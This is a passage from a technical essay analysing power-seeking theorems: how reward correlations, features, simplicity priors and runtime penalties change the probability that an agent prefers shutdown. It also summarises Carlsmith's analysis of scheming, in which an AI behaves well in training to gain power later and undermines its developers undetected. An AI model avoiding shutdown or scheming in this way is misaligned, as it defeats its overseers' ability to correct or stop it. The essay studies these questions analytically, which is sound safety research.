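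None of these proposals singles out a machine for weighting reward functions. One can still agree on a group of acceptable machines and ask which conclusions hold on all of them. If any two machines in the group can run each other's programs with at most 20 extra bits, the odds of one outcome against another can differ between them by a factor of up to $2^{40}$. Suppose the odds against shutdown are $2^{39}$ to 1 on one machine, which is about what the gamma code gives for the last label. The invariance theorem then doesn't rule out another machine in the group on which shutdown is twice as probable as the hub.

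## Smooth, correlated and feature-based rewards

Besides description length, another reason to give the rearrangements of a reward function unequal weights is that real reward functions usually treat similar situations alike. Pac-Man scores points by eating dots, so two screens that differ only in the position of a ghost are worth about the same. Turner raised this objection to his own theorems. People reward an agent for features of its environment that they can observe, such as a touchdown or a solved Rubik's cube. Most rearrangements of such a reward would give one state a high reward and a nearly identical state a low one, with no simple rule behind the difference.

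The rewards of different states are therefore correlated, whereas IID rewards are drawn separately for each state. The counting results still hold under some kinds of correlation, but other kinds nearly cancel them.

### Exchangeability

A distribution over reward functions is exchangeable if relabeling the states never changes it, so all reward functions in an orbit are equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) calls such distributions symmetric and uses them to define a "randomly generated" utility function. Its agents face finite decision trees instead of MDPs and assign a utility to each final outcome. The definition is meant to capture ignorance about what an agent ultimately wants. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to expect one outcome to have a higher utility than another.

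Exchangeable rewards need not be independent. For example, take the six ways of assigning the rewards 5, 2 and 0 to the endings $S$, $A$ and $B$, and give each a probability of 1/6. If $S$ has reward 5, $A$ can't, so the rewards are dependent, but swapping any two endings leaves the distribution unchanged.

The counting results need only this weaker property, exchangeability. Drawing from an exchangeable distribution is equivalent to first picking an orbit and then picking one of its members uniformly at random. If the option-preserving action is weakly optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the members of every orbit, it is weakly optimal with at least that probability, regardless of how likely each orbit is.

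The argument from ignorance works only if the labels carry no information, though. Someone who knows that one ending is a switched-off machine and the others are running machines knows which endings resemble each other. An exchangeable distribution therefore describes their beliefs poorly, even if they know nothing about the agent's goals.

### One shutdown state and 100 alternatives

Suppose an average-reward agent can shut down or settle in any of 100 other endings, and each of the 101 rewards has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let every pair of rewards have the same correlation $\rho$. We can then write each reward as

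$$R_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i,$$

where $Z$ is a draw that all endings share and $E_i$ is a separate draw for each ending. The shared part adds the same amount to every reward, so only the separate parts determine which ending is best. Shutdown is best with probability 1/101 at any correlation from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, all endings tie.

Now let only the 100 alternatives share $Z$, while the reward in shutdown is independent of the rest. If $M$ is the highest of 100 independent standard normal draws, which is about 2.51 on average, shutdown is best when its reward exceeds $\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,M$. The difference between shutdown's reward and $\sqrt{\rho}\,Z$ is normal with variance $1+\rho$, so shutdown is best with probability

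$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\;M\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$. The table also gives the result for the toy environment's 1,048,574 alternatives.

| Correlation among the alternatives | Shutdown's share, 100 alternatives | Shutdown's share, 1,048,574 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.3% |
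| 0.9 | 28% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 43% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.9, multiplying the number of alternatives by 10,000 only cuts shutdown's share roughly in half, because the alternatives are close to a single option with small variations.

Shutdown's share depends on how much more the alternatives' rewards correlate with each other than with shutdown's. If shutdown has a correlation of $r$ with every alternative, $1+\rho-2r$ replaces $1+\rho$ in the formula. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, shutdown's share is 8 percent, the same as with $\rho = 0.5$ and $r = 0$. Unequal variances also break exchangeability. If all 101 rewards are independent but shutdown's has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its share is about 11 percent, because an ending with more variable rewards is more often the best (and more often the worst).

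Shutdown's share never exceeds one half in the table. Shutdown is the best ending only if it beats every alternative, and its chance of beating any particular one is 1/2. This limit holds for any pattern of correlations, as long as swapping the rewards of shutdown and at least one alternative leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The much larger majorities that come from having many alternatives do depend on the correlations.

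The orbit theorem for distributions still holds here. The orbit has 101 members, one for each ending that could be the independent one. With $\rho = 0.9$, shutdown's share is 28 percent when it is the independent ending and 0.7 percent in each of the other 100 members. Averaging its share over the whole orbit gives 1/101, just as averaging over shutdown's possible labels gave the equal-weight result, but here we know which ending is independent.

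### Correlation and POWER

Even an exchangeable correlation can reduce POWER. When all 101 rewards are equally correlated, the agent goes to the hub in 100 of 101 cases at any $\rho$ below 1, but it gains less by doing so. For an average-reward agent, shutdown has a POWER of 0 in this example. The hub's POWER is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times 2.51, which is 2.51 without correlation, 1.77 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.79 at $\rho = 0.9$. (The formal definition assumes bounded rewards, but these averages exist for normal rewards too.)

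Experimenters have measured POWER in gridworlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a small maze. For a short-sighted agent with a discount rate of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent with a discount rate of 0.99, it was concentrated in a few squares near the center. The experimenters drew each square's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so their measurements don't show how correlation between rewards would affect POWER.

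For a short-sighted agent, whose discount rate approaches 0, POWER approaches the expected reward of the best square the agent can occupy next. If each square's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, POWER is 0.80 at a junction with four choices, including staying put, and 0.67 at a dead end with two. Suppose instead that all squares share one uniform draw with a probability of 90 percent, and otherwise each has its own. This distribution is exchangeable, and any two rewards have a correlation of 0.9. POWER is then 0.530 at the junction and 0.517 at the dead end, so the gap is a tenth of its original size.

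### Rewards that change gradually

In many environments, the correlation between two states' rewards depends on how close the states are. For example, the rewards of 101 endings in a row form a random walk if each reward equals the previous one plus an independent normal step with mean 0. The best ending is then the walk's highest point.

If shutdown is at one end of the row, it is best when a walk that starts there never rises above its starting point. For a walk of $n$ steps the probability of this is

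$$\binom{2n}{n}\frac{1}{4^n} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

Shutdown's share is 5.6 percent with 100 alternatives and 0.055 percent with the roughly one million in the toy environment. The latter is more than 500 times the share under IID rewards. Adding options still lowers the share, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

If shutdown were in the middle of the row, it would have to beat 50 endings on each side, and the probability of that is only 0.63 percent, less than 1/101. Gradual change therefore increases shutdown's share only if shutdown is an extreme case among the endings. A switched-off machine is often an extreme case, as with the penalties for energy use and noise.

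### Permuting features instead of states

Turner adapted the theorems to rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each state $s$ has a feature vector $f(s)$, a short list of numbers that describe it. The reward is

$$R(s) = \alpha \cdot f(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a list of weights, one for each feature. With a trillion states, nobody could choose a separate reward for each, but people can choose a handful of weights. Rearranging a reward function now means rearranging its weights.

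His main example is a gridworld in which an average-reward agent goes left or right. On the left it can settle on a blank square or a triangle. On the right it can settle on a blank square, a circle or a star. The right has three endings and the left two, so the right contains only one full copy of the left, and the unfeatured theorem guarantees only that the agent goes right for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit.

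Now let the reward depend only on the shape, with one weight for each shape and 0 for blank squares. Left is strictly better only if the triangle has the highest weight and that weight is positive. Swapping the triangle's weight with either the circle's or the star's then makes right strictly better. Each weight vector that favors left therefore has two rearrangements that favor right, so right is weakly optimal for at least 2/3 of each orbit. If the three weights are independent standard normal draws, right is strictly better with probability 58 percent and left with probability 29 percent. In the remaining 12.5 percent of cases, all three weights are negative, so a blank square is the best option on either side and left and right are equally good.

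Features strengthened the guarantee here, but other features can destroy it. Turner tests whether moving a state to its counterpart on the other side and then reading off the features always gives the same result as reading off the features first and then swapping their names. If so, the symmetry between states carries over to the weights. The triangle passes because moving it to the circle's square has the same effect as renaming "triangle" as "circle".

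Coordinates can fail the test. Suppose the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical position. Going left leads to $(-1,0)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and going right leads to $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$. If both weights are $-1$, the best ending on the left has reward 2 and the best on the right has reward $-1$. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so this weight vector is the only member of its orbit. It strictly favors left, so no theorem can show that most of every orbit favors right. But reversing the signs of both weights exchanges the two sides, so any distribution that treats the weight vectors $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ alike makes left and right equally likely to be best.

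A count over plausible weight vectors therefore replaces the orbit theorem. With $n$ suitable permutations of the weights, the $n/(n+1)$ guarantee covers the plausible members of each orbit if permuting a plausible vector that favors closing always gives another plausible vector. This is the same closure condition as before, applied to a much smaller set.

A list of plausible weights sometimes makes the permutations unnecessary. Turner considered training an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end as its reward.

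- If at least one weight is positive, he expected the agent to learn to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires survival.
- If all weights are negative, he expected it to get rid of its resources and then not to care whether it loses.
- If all weights are zero, it learns nothing and soon loses.

Permuting the weights never moves a vector from one of these groups to another, so the outcome depends on which groups are plausible. A reader doubted the negative-weight case, arguing that an agent that wants to end the game with few resources might first cripple its opponent to prevent interference. Turner replied that he had assumed an opponent with a fixed policy, and agreed that other games could create such incentives. He has since called the analysis correct in its narrow claims but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because it treats reward functions as a trained agent's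 goals.

Turner also gave a case in which feature-based rewards remove the advantage survival gets from leading to more possible outcomes. If the only two features are whether the agent is dead and whether it is alive, swapping their weights turns a reward that favors survival into one that favors death, and vice versa. The ratio of rewards favoring survival to rewards favoring death is then about 1 to 1, whereas for arbitrary rewards over states it might be 1,000 to 1 or more.

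### The angle at a feature vector

For weighted sums, geometry gives shutdown's exact share. Shutdown is strictly the best ending for the weight vectors

$$C = \{\alpha : \alpha \cdot (f(S) - f(s)) > 0 \ \text{ for every other ending } s\}.$$

This set is a cone, since multiplying $\alpha$ by a positive number doesn't change which ending is best. If the weights are independent standard normal draws, every direction of $\alpha$ is equally likely, and shutdown's share is the fraction of all directions that lie in the cone.

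The share is zero if $f(S)$ lies in the convex hull of the other feature vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Shutdown's reward is then a weighted average of the other endings' rewards, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For example, suppose a robot can shut down in the center of a room or settle in any of its four corners, and its coordinates are the only features. Some corner is then at least as good as shutdown, whatever weights the reward function gives the coordinates.

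With two features, the convex hull is a polygon, and the angle of the cone at a corner is 180 degrees minus the interior angle there. Suppose the feature vectors of a million endings form a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points. Only the four corners can be best with more than zero probability, and each has a cone of 90 degrees. Shutdown has a share of 25 percent if it is at a corner and 0 if it is anywhere else. Under IID rewards, its share would be one in a million in either case.

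Adding endings can't increase the probability that shutdown is optimal, because each one adds a condition that $\alpha$ must meet, but it can leave that probability unchanged. Suppose the features are temperature and height, measured relative to the shutdown state, so that $f(S) = (0,0)$. If the agent can also settle in $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, shutdown is best when both weights are negative, which happens with probability 25 percent. This stays the same however many endings we add that are warmer and higher than shutdown. But adding a single colder and lower ending at $(-1,-1)$ reduces it to zero, because shutdown is then inside the triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

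The earlier examples can be described the same way. If every ending has a feature of its own, rewards are IID and each of $M$ endings has a share of $1/M$. The 100 correlated alternatives have one feature in common and one each of their own, and shutdown's 28 percent at $\rho = 0.9$ is the size of its cone among all directions in 102 dimensions. Twenty independent features, unlike two, are enough to tell a million endings apart. In the toy environment with 20 on-off sensors and shutdown at label 733,412, shutdown is best only if the sensors that read 1 there have positive weights and the others have negative weights. This has probability $2^{-20}$, almost exactly the share that counting endings gives.

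The choice of features matters as much as the choice of state labels did. Suppose three endings have temperatures of $-1$, 0 and 1, and shutdown is the middle one. If temperature is the only feature, shutdown is never strictly best. If the square of the temperature is a second feature, the three vectors are $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and shutdown has a share of 25 percent, because the reward can now favor a moderate temperature.

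### Weighted sums with short programs

Normally distributed weights almost never make a feature irrelevant, whereas a short program leaves most features out, and this can change shutdown's share enormously. Suppose 20 features measure signs of activity, such as energy use, noise and movement. All 20 are 0 after shutdown and above 0 in every other ending. For each feature, there is an ending in which it is high and the others are almost 0.

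Under normal weights, shutdown is strictly best essentially only if all 20 weights are negative, which happens about once in a million draws. Now consider programs that list some of the features and give each a weight of $+1$ or $-1$. Shutdown is best if every feature on the list has a weight of $-1$. With one feature on the list, that is half of the programs, and with two it is a quarter. If each listed feature adds 6 bits to the program, long lists carry so little weight that shutdown's overall share is

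$$\frac{(1+2^{-6})^{20}-1}{(1+2^{-5})^{20}-1} \approx 43\%.$$

The numerator is the total weight of all lists with only negative signs, and the denominator is the total weight of all lists. The result depends on shutdown having an extreme value for every feature. If, for each feature, some other ending had a lower value than shutdown, no program that penalizes a single feature would make shutdown strictly best.

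### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad uses similarity between states to challenge the counting argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the orbit theorem, entering it tends to be optimal.

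Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two replies, both with drawbacks. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger has an easy technical fix, because designers only need to tell their agents about Dreamland, and an agent that resists being switched off would go there to count sheep of its own accord.

Alternatively, they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent is hardly more attracted to a huge network of states than to a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

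The normal model illustrates how strong the second reply is. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, there are three endings outside it, and all 103 rewards have the same normal distribution. If the rewards are independent, the probability that the best ending is in Dreamland is 97 percent. If Dreamland's rewards have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and are uncorrelated with the rest, the probability falls to about 49 percent. If all of Dreamland's states have the same reward, it is 25 percent, the same as for one shutdown state.

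The reply still relies on counting, but it counts something like the number of outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about, rather than the number of states. Dreamland is a tight cluster of feature vectors, so the cones of all its states together cover about the same directions as the cone of one state would. This supports the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown only if the endings outside Dreamland are more varied than the ones inside it. That is plausible for an agent that could otherwise act in the whole world, but it is a claim about what reward functions respond to, and no theorem about permutations of states establishes it. The same discount must also apply to states in which the agent stays on, if they differ only in ways it doesn't care about.

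Thorstad uses a moral example to make the same point about adding bad options. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at $-100$. Now add blackmail at $-150$ and murder at $-500$. If all rearrangements of these values were equally likely, the probability that helping is best would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. But suppose that all the values come from a single feature, the harm done, and that its weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Helping is then at one end of the scale both before and after the addition, so the probability stays at 1/2. Thorstad thinks even this is far too pessimistic about himself, because it wasn't just luck that he didn't grow up with the opposite values.

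## Penalizing runtime as well as length

Description length ignores running time, so the proof of Turner's theorem can rely on a search through permutations that, in the toy environment, no physical computer could finish. Someone who expects an agent's reward function to be computable in practice therefore has a reason to penalize running time as well as length.

### Levin's Kt and the speed priors

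Leonid Levin's complexity measure $Kt$ adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left\{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\right\}.$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to output $x$. Doubling the running time increases the penalty as much as adding one bit to the program.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, used a similar idea to define a probability distribution. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes how to sample from this distribution with a coin. The sampler tosses the coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses, $i$, sets a time allowance of $2^i$ steps. The sampler then runs the machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, the sampler tosses the coin to determine the bit and halves the allowance.

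A program of $l$ bits that needs $t$ steps must therefore start with an allowance of about $2^l t$, which has probability about $2^{-l}/t$. The coin must also produce the program's bits, which has probability $2^{-l}$. The program's total weight is therefore about $2^{-2l}/t$, so length is penalized twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove this up to a constant factor and propose a variant with weight $2^{-l}/t$, which penalizes length once, as $Kt$ does.

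These weightings can rank two programs in opposite orders. For example, one program might have 10 bits and run for $2^{20}$ steps, while another has 20 bits and runs for 32 steps.

| Weighting | 10 bits, $2^{20}$ steps | 20 bits, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Filan and colleagues | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-25}$ |
| Schmidhuber | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-45}$ |

If only length counts, the slow program has 1,024 times the weight of the fast one. Under Schmidhuber's prior, it still has 32 times the weight. Under the variant, the fast program has 32 times the weight of the slow one.

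Both speed priors limit the total weight of strings that are slow to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that under their prior, the strings that no program can output within $t$ steps have a combined weight of at most $1/t$. They also show that a program can approximate either prior to any desired accuracy, although not in polynomial time. No program can do this for the length-only prior.

These priors are defined for strings, whereas a reward function returns a number for every state. In the calculations below, a reward program's running time is the most steps it takes on any state, and each reward function $R$ has weight proportional to $2^{-Kt(R)}$.

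Penalizing runtime lowers shutdown's minimum share only modestly. If a program of $k$ bits rewards shutdown and takes $t$ steps, its reward function has a share of at least $2^{-k}/t$. In the toy environment, comparing a state's label with shutdown's label takes about 20 steps, one for each binary digit, and with a billion endings it would take about 30. The minimum therefore shrinks only in proportion to the number of digits, while the equal-weight share shrinks in proportion to the number of endings.

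*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that step counts don't give a usable prior without a simplicity term. The number of programs that can finish in $t$ steps may grow exponentially with $t$, in which case weights of $1/t$ add up to infinity. In a finite environment with finitely many reward values, the sum is finite, but the weights are nearly equal. For example, a program can store a patternless table of a million rewards as a decision tree and find any entry by branching on the 20 binary digits of its label. On a machine that can jump to any part of its program in one step, this takes about 20 steps, however long the program is.

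Every reward table then has at least about 1/20 of the weight of any other. In the toy environment, each reward function that strictly favors shutdown has $N$ rearrangements that favor the hub, so the functions that strictly favor shutdown have at most about $20/N$ of the total weight, or 2 in 100,000. The length penalty keeps short programs important.

### The cost of a permutation in running time

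Turner remarked of his Minesweeper example that safe procedures can't be much faster than unsafe ones, because swapping a tile's coordinates also adds little runtime. Swapping two coordinates is indeed quick, but the proof of his theorem finds its permutation by brute force.

No published theorem appears to cover the runtime-penalized case, but a bound follows from the weighted lemma. Let a program for the permutation $\phi$ have length $l_\phi$ and take at most $t_\phi$ steps, and let the program that attains $Kt(R)$ take $t_R$ steps. Applying $\phi$ to the label and then running the program for $R$ gives

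$$Kt(\phi\cdot R) \le Kt(R) + l_\phi + \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{t_\phi}{t_R}\right) + c,$$

where $c$ covers the joining instructions and any constant slowdown from running the two programs together. The lemma then guarantees option-preserving reward functions a fraction $q = 2^{-b}$ of the weight of option-closing ones, where $b$ is the largest total loss in bits.

The new term depends on how the two running times compare. If both programs take a million steps, it adds one bit. If the reward program takes 1,000 steps and the permutation takes 40, it adds about 0.06 bits. A given permutation adds the most bits when the reward function is fast to compute, as many of the simplest ones are.

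A search through all permutations of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states may have to test $|\mathcal{S}|!$ candidates. Even at one step per test, the runtime penalty would be $\log_2(|\mathcal{S}|!)$ bits, which is 22 bits for 10 states and 525 for 100. The guaranteed share for 100 states would then be about $10^{-158}$, before counting the length of the search program. Restricting the search to involutions reduces the penalty to 13 and 274 bits, because there are only 9,496 involutions of 10 states and about $2.4 \times 10^{82}$ of 100. The search could find a suitable permutation early, but the proof doesn't show that it will. Under a runtime penalty, the original proof therefore guarantees only a negligible share except in tiny environments.

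Storing the permutation instead of searching for it doesn't help much. A typical permutation of 100 states takes about 525 bits to write down, so storing it adds roughly as much to $Kt$ as finding it does. Under Schmidhuber's prior, length counts twice, so storing it would add about 1,050 bits to the penalty, which is more than searching would add.

Some permutations have programs that are both short and fast. Suppose a reward program reads all 20 digits of a label, and comparing the label with two stored labels takes another 40 steps. Swapping those two states then makes the program take at most three times as long, which adds up to 1.6 bits to the runtime penalty. If the reward program reads only one digit, such as the reading of a single sensor, the same swap adds up to 5.4 bits. Storing the two labels adds to the program's length as before.

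Finding a second state to swap with shutdown may take longer, but not nearly as long as trying permutations. In an environment with 1,024 states and two actions in each, a program can check every transition in about 2,048 steps. The runtime penalty is then about 11 bits, and it grows by only one bit each time the number of states doubles.

Negating the reward adds an even smaller penalty. If the change of sign takes one step, the time penalty rises by at most one bit, and by only 0.07 bits if the reward program already takes 20 steps. In the 20-step case, with 3 bits for the extra length, option-preserving reward functions have at least 10.6 percent of the combined weight, compared with 11.1 percent without a runtime penalty. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the 3 bits count twice and this minimum falls to about 1.5 percent. As before, the argument requires the closing action to lead to a single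 outcome.

Changing the machine can shift these figures by more than the constant that bounds the change in length alone. Filan and colleagues assume that a universal machine can simulate others with a polynomial slowdown. If one machine needs $t^2$ steps where another needs $t$, the logarithm of the running time doubles. That adds 4.3 bits for a program that takes 20 steps and 20 bits for one that takes a million, so no single constant covers all programs. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives the example of checking whether a string consists of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. A machine with one tape can do this in time proportional to $n \log n$ for a string of $n$ digits, and a machine with two tapes can do it in time proportional to $n$.

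### Evaluating the reward, planning and acting

So far, the penalty has applied to the program that evaluates the reward. It could instead apply to the planning that finds an optimal policy, or to running that policy. These penalties can give very different weights to the same reward function.

The reward for shutdown and the count of sensors that read 1 are both 5-bit reward functions in the inventory of short programs. Suppose the planner is given the highest possible reward and tries the endings one at a time, shutdown first and the rest in label order, until it finds one with that reward. If weights are inversely proportional to time, the penalties compare as follows.

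| What the penalty counts | Reward for shutdown | Count of sensors | Advantage for shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits read in one evaluation | 20 | 20 | none |
| Endings tried while planning | 1 | 1,048,575 | about a million to one |
| Actions needed to reach the ending | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 |

The middle row depends heavily on the planner. A planner that used the structure of the count could work out in about 20 steps that every sensor should read 1, which would reduce the advantage to about 20 to 1.

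**Evaluating the reward.** A reward that is cheap to evaluate can still give an agent a reason to stay operational for a long time. Suppose a robot's reward at each step is the reading of one sensor, which is 1 in the light and 0 in the dark. The robot stands under a lamp, and its battery lasts 10 steps. A charging station with its own lamp is 10 steps away along a dark path, so the robot can reach it only by leaving at once. If the battery runs out, the sensor reads 0 forever. With discount rate $\gamma$,

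- staying is worth $(1-\gamma^{10})/(1-\gamma)$,
- leaving is worth $\gamma^{10}/(1-\gamma)$.

Leaving is better when $\gamma^{10}$ is greater than 1/2, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.933. At $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving is worth 90.4 and staying 9.6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving is worth 3.5 and staying 6.5. Reading the sensor takes the same time in both cases, so a penalty on evaluation is the same whether the robot recharges or lets its battery run out.

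Reversing the sensor reading takes at most one more step to compute, and it removes the robot's reason to recharge. A robot rewarded for darkness can leave the light and let its battery run out, because an inactive sensor gives the same reward as a dark path.

A penalty on planning time does affect the robot's foresight. If the robot considers only the next $h$ steps and adds up the rewards without discounting, leaving looks better than staying only when $h$ is at least 21. A planner that tries every sequence of 21 moves, each either staying or walking, has to examine $2^{21}$ sequences. One that looks a single step ahead examines two. If planning time is the only difference, the short-sighted planner has about a million times the weight of the far-sighted one. The short-sighted planner has the same reward function, but it stays under the lamp until its battery is empty.

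A better algorithm reduces the computation needed to plan ahead. The robot has 11 possible positions and 11 battery levels, so it can be in at most 121 situations. A planner can work backwards from the last step, recording the best total for each situation. With two actions and 21 steps, this takes about 5,000 comparisons, so the short-sighted planner's advantage falls to about 2,500 to 1.

Planning can also take almost no computation if the reward function already encodes what to do. For example, the obedience reward in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* rewards an agent for following a prescribed policy. If that policy is to walk to the charger, a greedy robot walks there without looking ahead. A penalty on planning doesn't count the foresight built into the reward function, but a penalty on the reward program's length or running time may. The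 paper also extends its results to complexity measures that include computation time.

An existing policy may take very little time to run. "Walk ten steps, then stay" is a fast rule, even if finding it took millions of steps of computation. A penalty on the policy's runtime therefore favors doing the computation in advance, but it doesn't necessarily favor short-sighted behavior.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) analyzes where this work takes place in machine learning. Training can search for good rules in advance, or it can produce a system that itself searches for good actions while it runs. In the paper's toy model, training has $P$ bits of optimization power, where one bit cuts the set of remaining possibilities in half. The environment has $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. If it takes $f(x)$ bits to find a system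 that contributes $x$ bits of search in each situation, the total for each situation is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, suppose training must use 20 bits to produce each bit of search at run time. Those 20 bits would otherwise add $20/N$ bits to each situation, so search helps more when there are more than 20 situations. A limit on running time also limits $x$, so more of the behavior has to come from stored rules. In a familiar environment, a stored rule that sends the robot to its charger keeps the robot running as reliably as planning would.

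A length penalty can have the opposite effect. The same paper gives the example of a single long maze, where listing every turn takes many bits but a general maze-solving program is short. Suppose the list has 100 bits and takes 100 steps to follow, while the general program has 60 bits and checks each of the maze's 10,000 squares once. The list then has a $Kt$ of about 107 bits, and the general program about 73. If the general program tried all $2^{100}$ sequences of turns, its $Kt$ would be 160 bits, higher than the list's. $Kt$ therefore still allows search when it is efficient enough.

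A runtime penalty must also specify whether it applies to the longest or the average running time. *Deception I ain't got time for that* compares the two and suggests that the average may be preferable. If the penalty applies to the longest time, a policy that needs 1,000 steps for its hardest input and 10 for an easy one could use another 990 steps on the easy input for something else without increasing its penalty. A penalty on the average would increase with those extra steps.

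Even then, the penalty may not carry over to a goal the system selects for itself. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses the possibility that the fastest way to handle many tasks is to search over further programs. A fast search may try short programs first and stop at one that works, even if that program isn't fast. A runtime penalty on the outer search could then bring back a preference for simplicity in the programs the inner search finds.

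### Carlsmith's comparison of simplicity and speed

Carlsmith compares these two pressures in a report on scheming, where an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so training might find a schemer with an especially simple goal. But a schemer also has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and check when it can safely stop cooperating. If it undermines its developers in the meantime, it needs further reasoning to avoid getting caught.

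Carlsmith estimates the benefit of a simpler goal by how many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, it would save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, leaving out one such concept would save at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001 percent of the model. Carlsmith thinks the real saving is much smaller, because a scheming system would also need to understand honesty. The estimate should therefore count only the extra information needed to use an existing concept as a goal. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, referring to one of them takes no more than about 50 bits on average.

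To estimate the effect on speed, he considers a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the network needs ten of those steps to decide to cooperate during training, the decision uses about 0.1 percent of its computation. This is a thousand times the 0.0001 percent reduction in parameters, so he tentatively thinks the loss of speed outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

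$Kt$ would give the opposite answer for the same quantities. Increasing the running time from 10,000 to 10,010 steps adds about 0.0014 bits, which lowers the weight by 0.1 percent. Shortening the reference to a goal by 50 bits multiplies the weight by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. The answers differ because Carlsmith compares shares of a model's computation and parameters, while $Kt$ counts every bit of length but only the logarithm of running time.

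Carlsmith describes his calculation as initial and hazy. It may not apply to networks that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with their task or store the conclusion. The reasoning may also need extra parameters. He also says that differences of 0.1 percent of computation or 0.0001 percent of parameters matter only if training optimizes hard enough to detect them, and that choices such as when to stop training could easily have a larger effect.

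## Which weighting describes the goals of an agent

Carlsmith's estimate is about the goals that training tends to produce. A distribution over goals can also describe an observer's uncertainty about an agent, or the mistakes its designer is likely to make, and each of the three needs its own weights.

### An observer's ignorance

Tarsney uses randomly generated utility functions, which give each final outcome a number from 0 to 1, to represent an observer's ignorance. He requires their distribution to be symmetric, meaning that relabeling the outcomes doesn't change it, and to meet two other conditions.

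- It is regular, so every set of utility functions with some volume has positive probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so functions that give all outcomes the same utility have probability zero. Tarsney's reason is that a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent.

He assumes nothing else, not even that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. A "random agent" draws its utility function from a distribution of this kind, maximizes expected utility and picks at random between equally good options.

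Tarsney measures power by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves a result for each of four ways one position can offer more than another.

| What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the weaker position's lotteries, and others | more than half the time |
| All of them, with room to shift probability in every direction | always |
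| A relabeled copy of them, and other lotteries | at least half the time |
| A relabeled copy, with room to shift probability in every direction | more than half the time |

An option that offers a relabeled copy of another option's lotteries, plus additional ones, is not always more likely to be chosen. Suppose going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of these, so going down offers a relabeled copy and an additional lottery. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and these preferences are equally likely.

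A simplicity prior violates all three conditions. It isn't symmetric, because some labels have shorter descriptions than others. It gives constant functions positive probability. It also isn't regular, because it puts all its weight on the countably many computable functions, a set with zero volume.

The failure of regularity matters little when one position offers every lottery that a weaker position offers, plus others. For this case, Tarsney's proof requires only that every small neighborhood of a utility function has positive probability. Every such neighborhood contains a function with only rational values, which some program computes, so a simplicity prior gives the neighborhood positive probability. The proof doesn't use symmetry either, and constant functions only add ties. Tarsney doesn't discuss simplicity priors, but his result therefore holds for them on any reference machine.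 His results about relabeled copies depend on symmetry and can fail under these priors.

The toy environment is a case of relabeled copies, because a robot that goes to the hub can no longer shut down. If we add a transition from the hub to the shutdown state, going to the hub gives up nothing, so no weighting can make shutting down immediately strictly better. With shutdown at label 1 and weights from the Elias delta code, the 52.8 percent of rewards that favored shutdown now make both first actions optimal, and the other 47.2 percent strictly favor the hub. A robot that flips a coin when indifferent goes to the hub first 73.6 percent of the time, but it still ends up shut down 52.8 percent of the time, because it sometimes goes to the hub and then shuts down.

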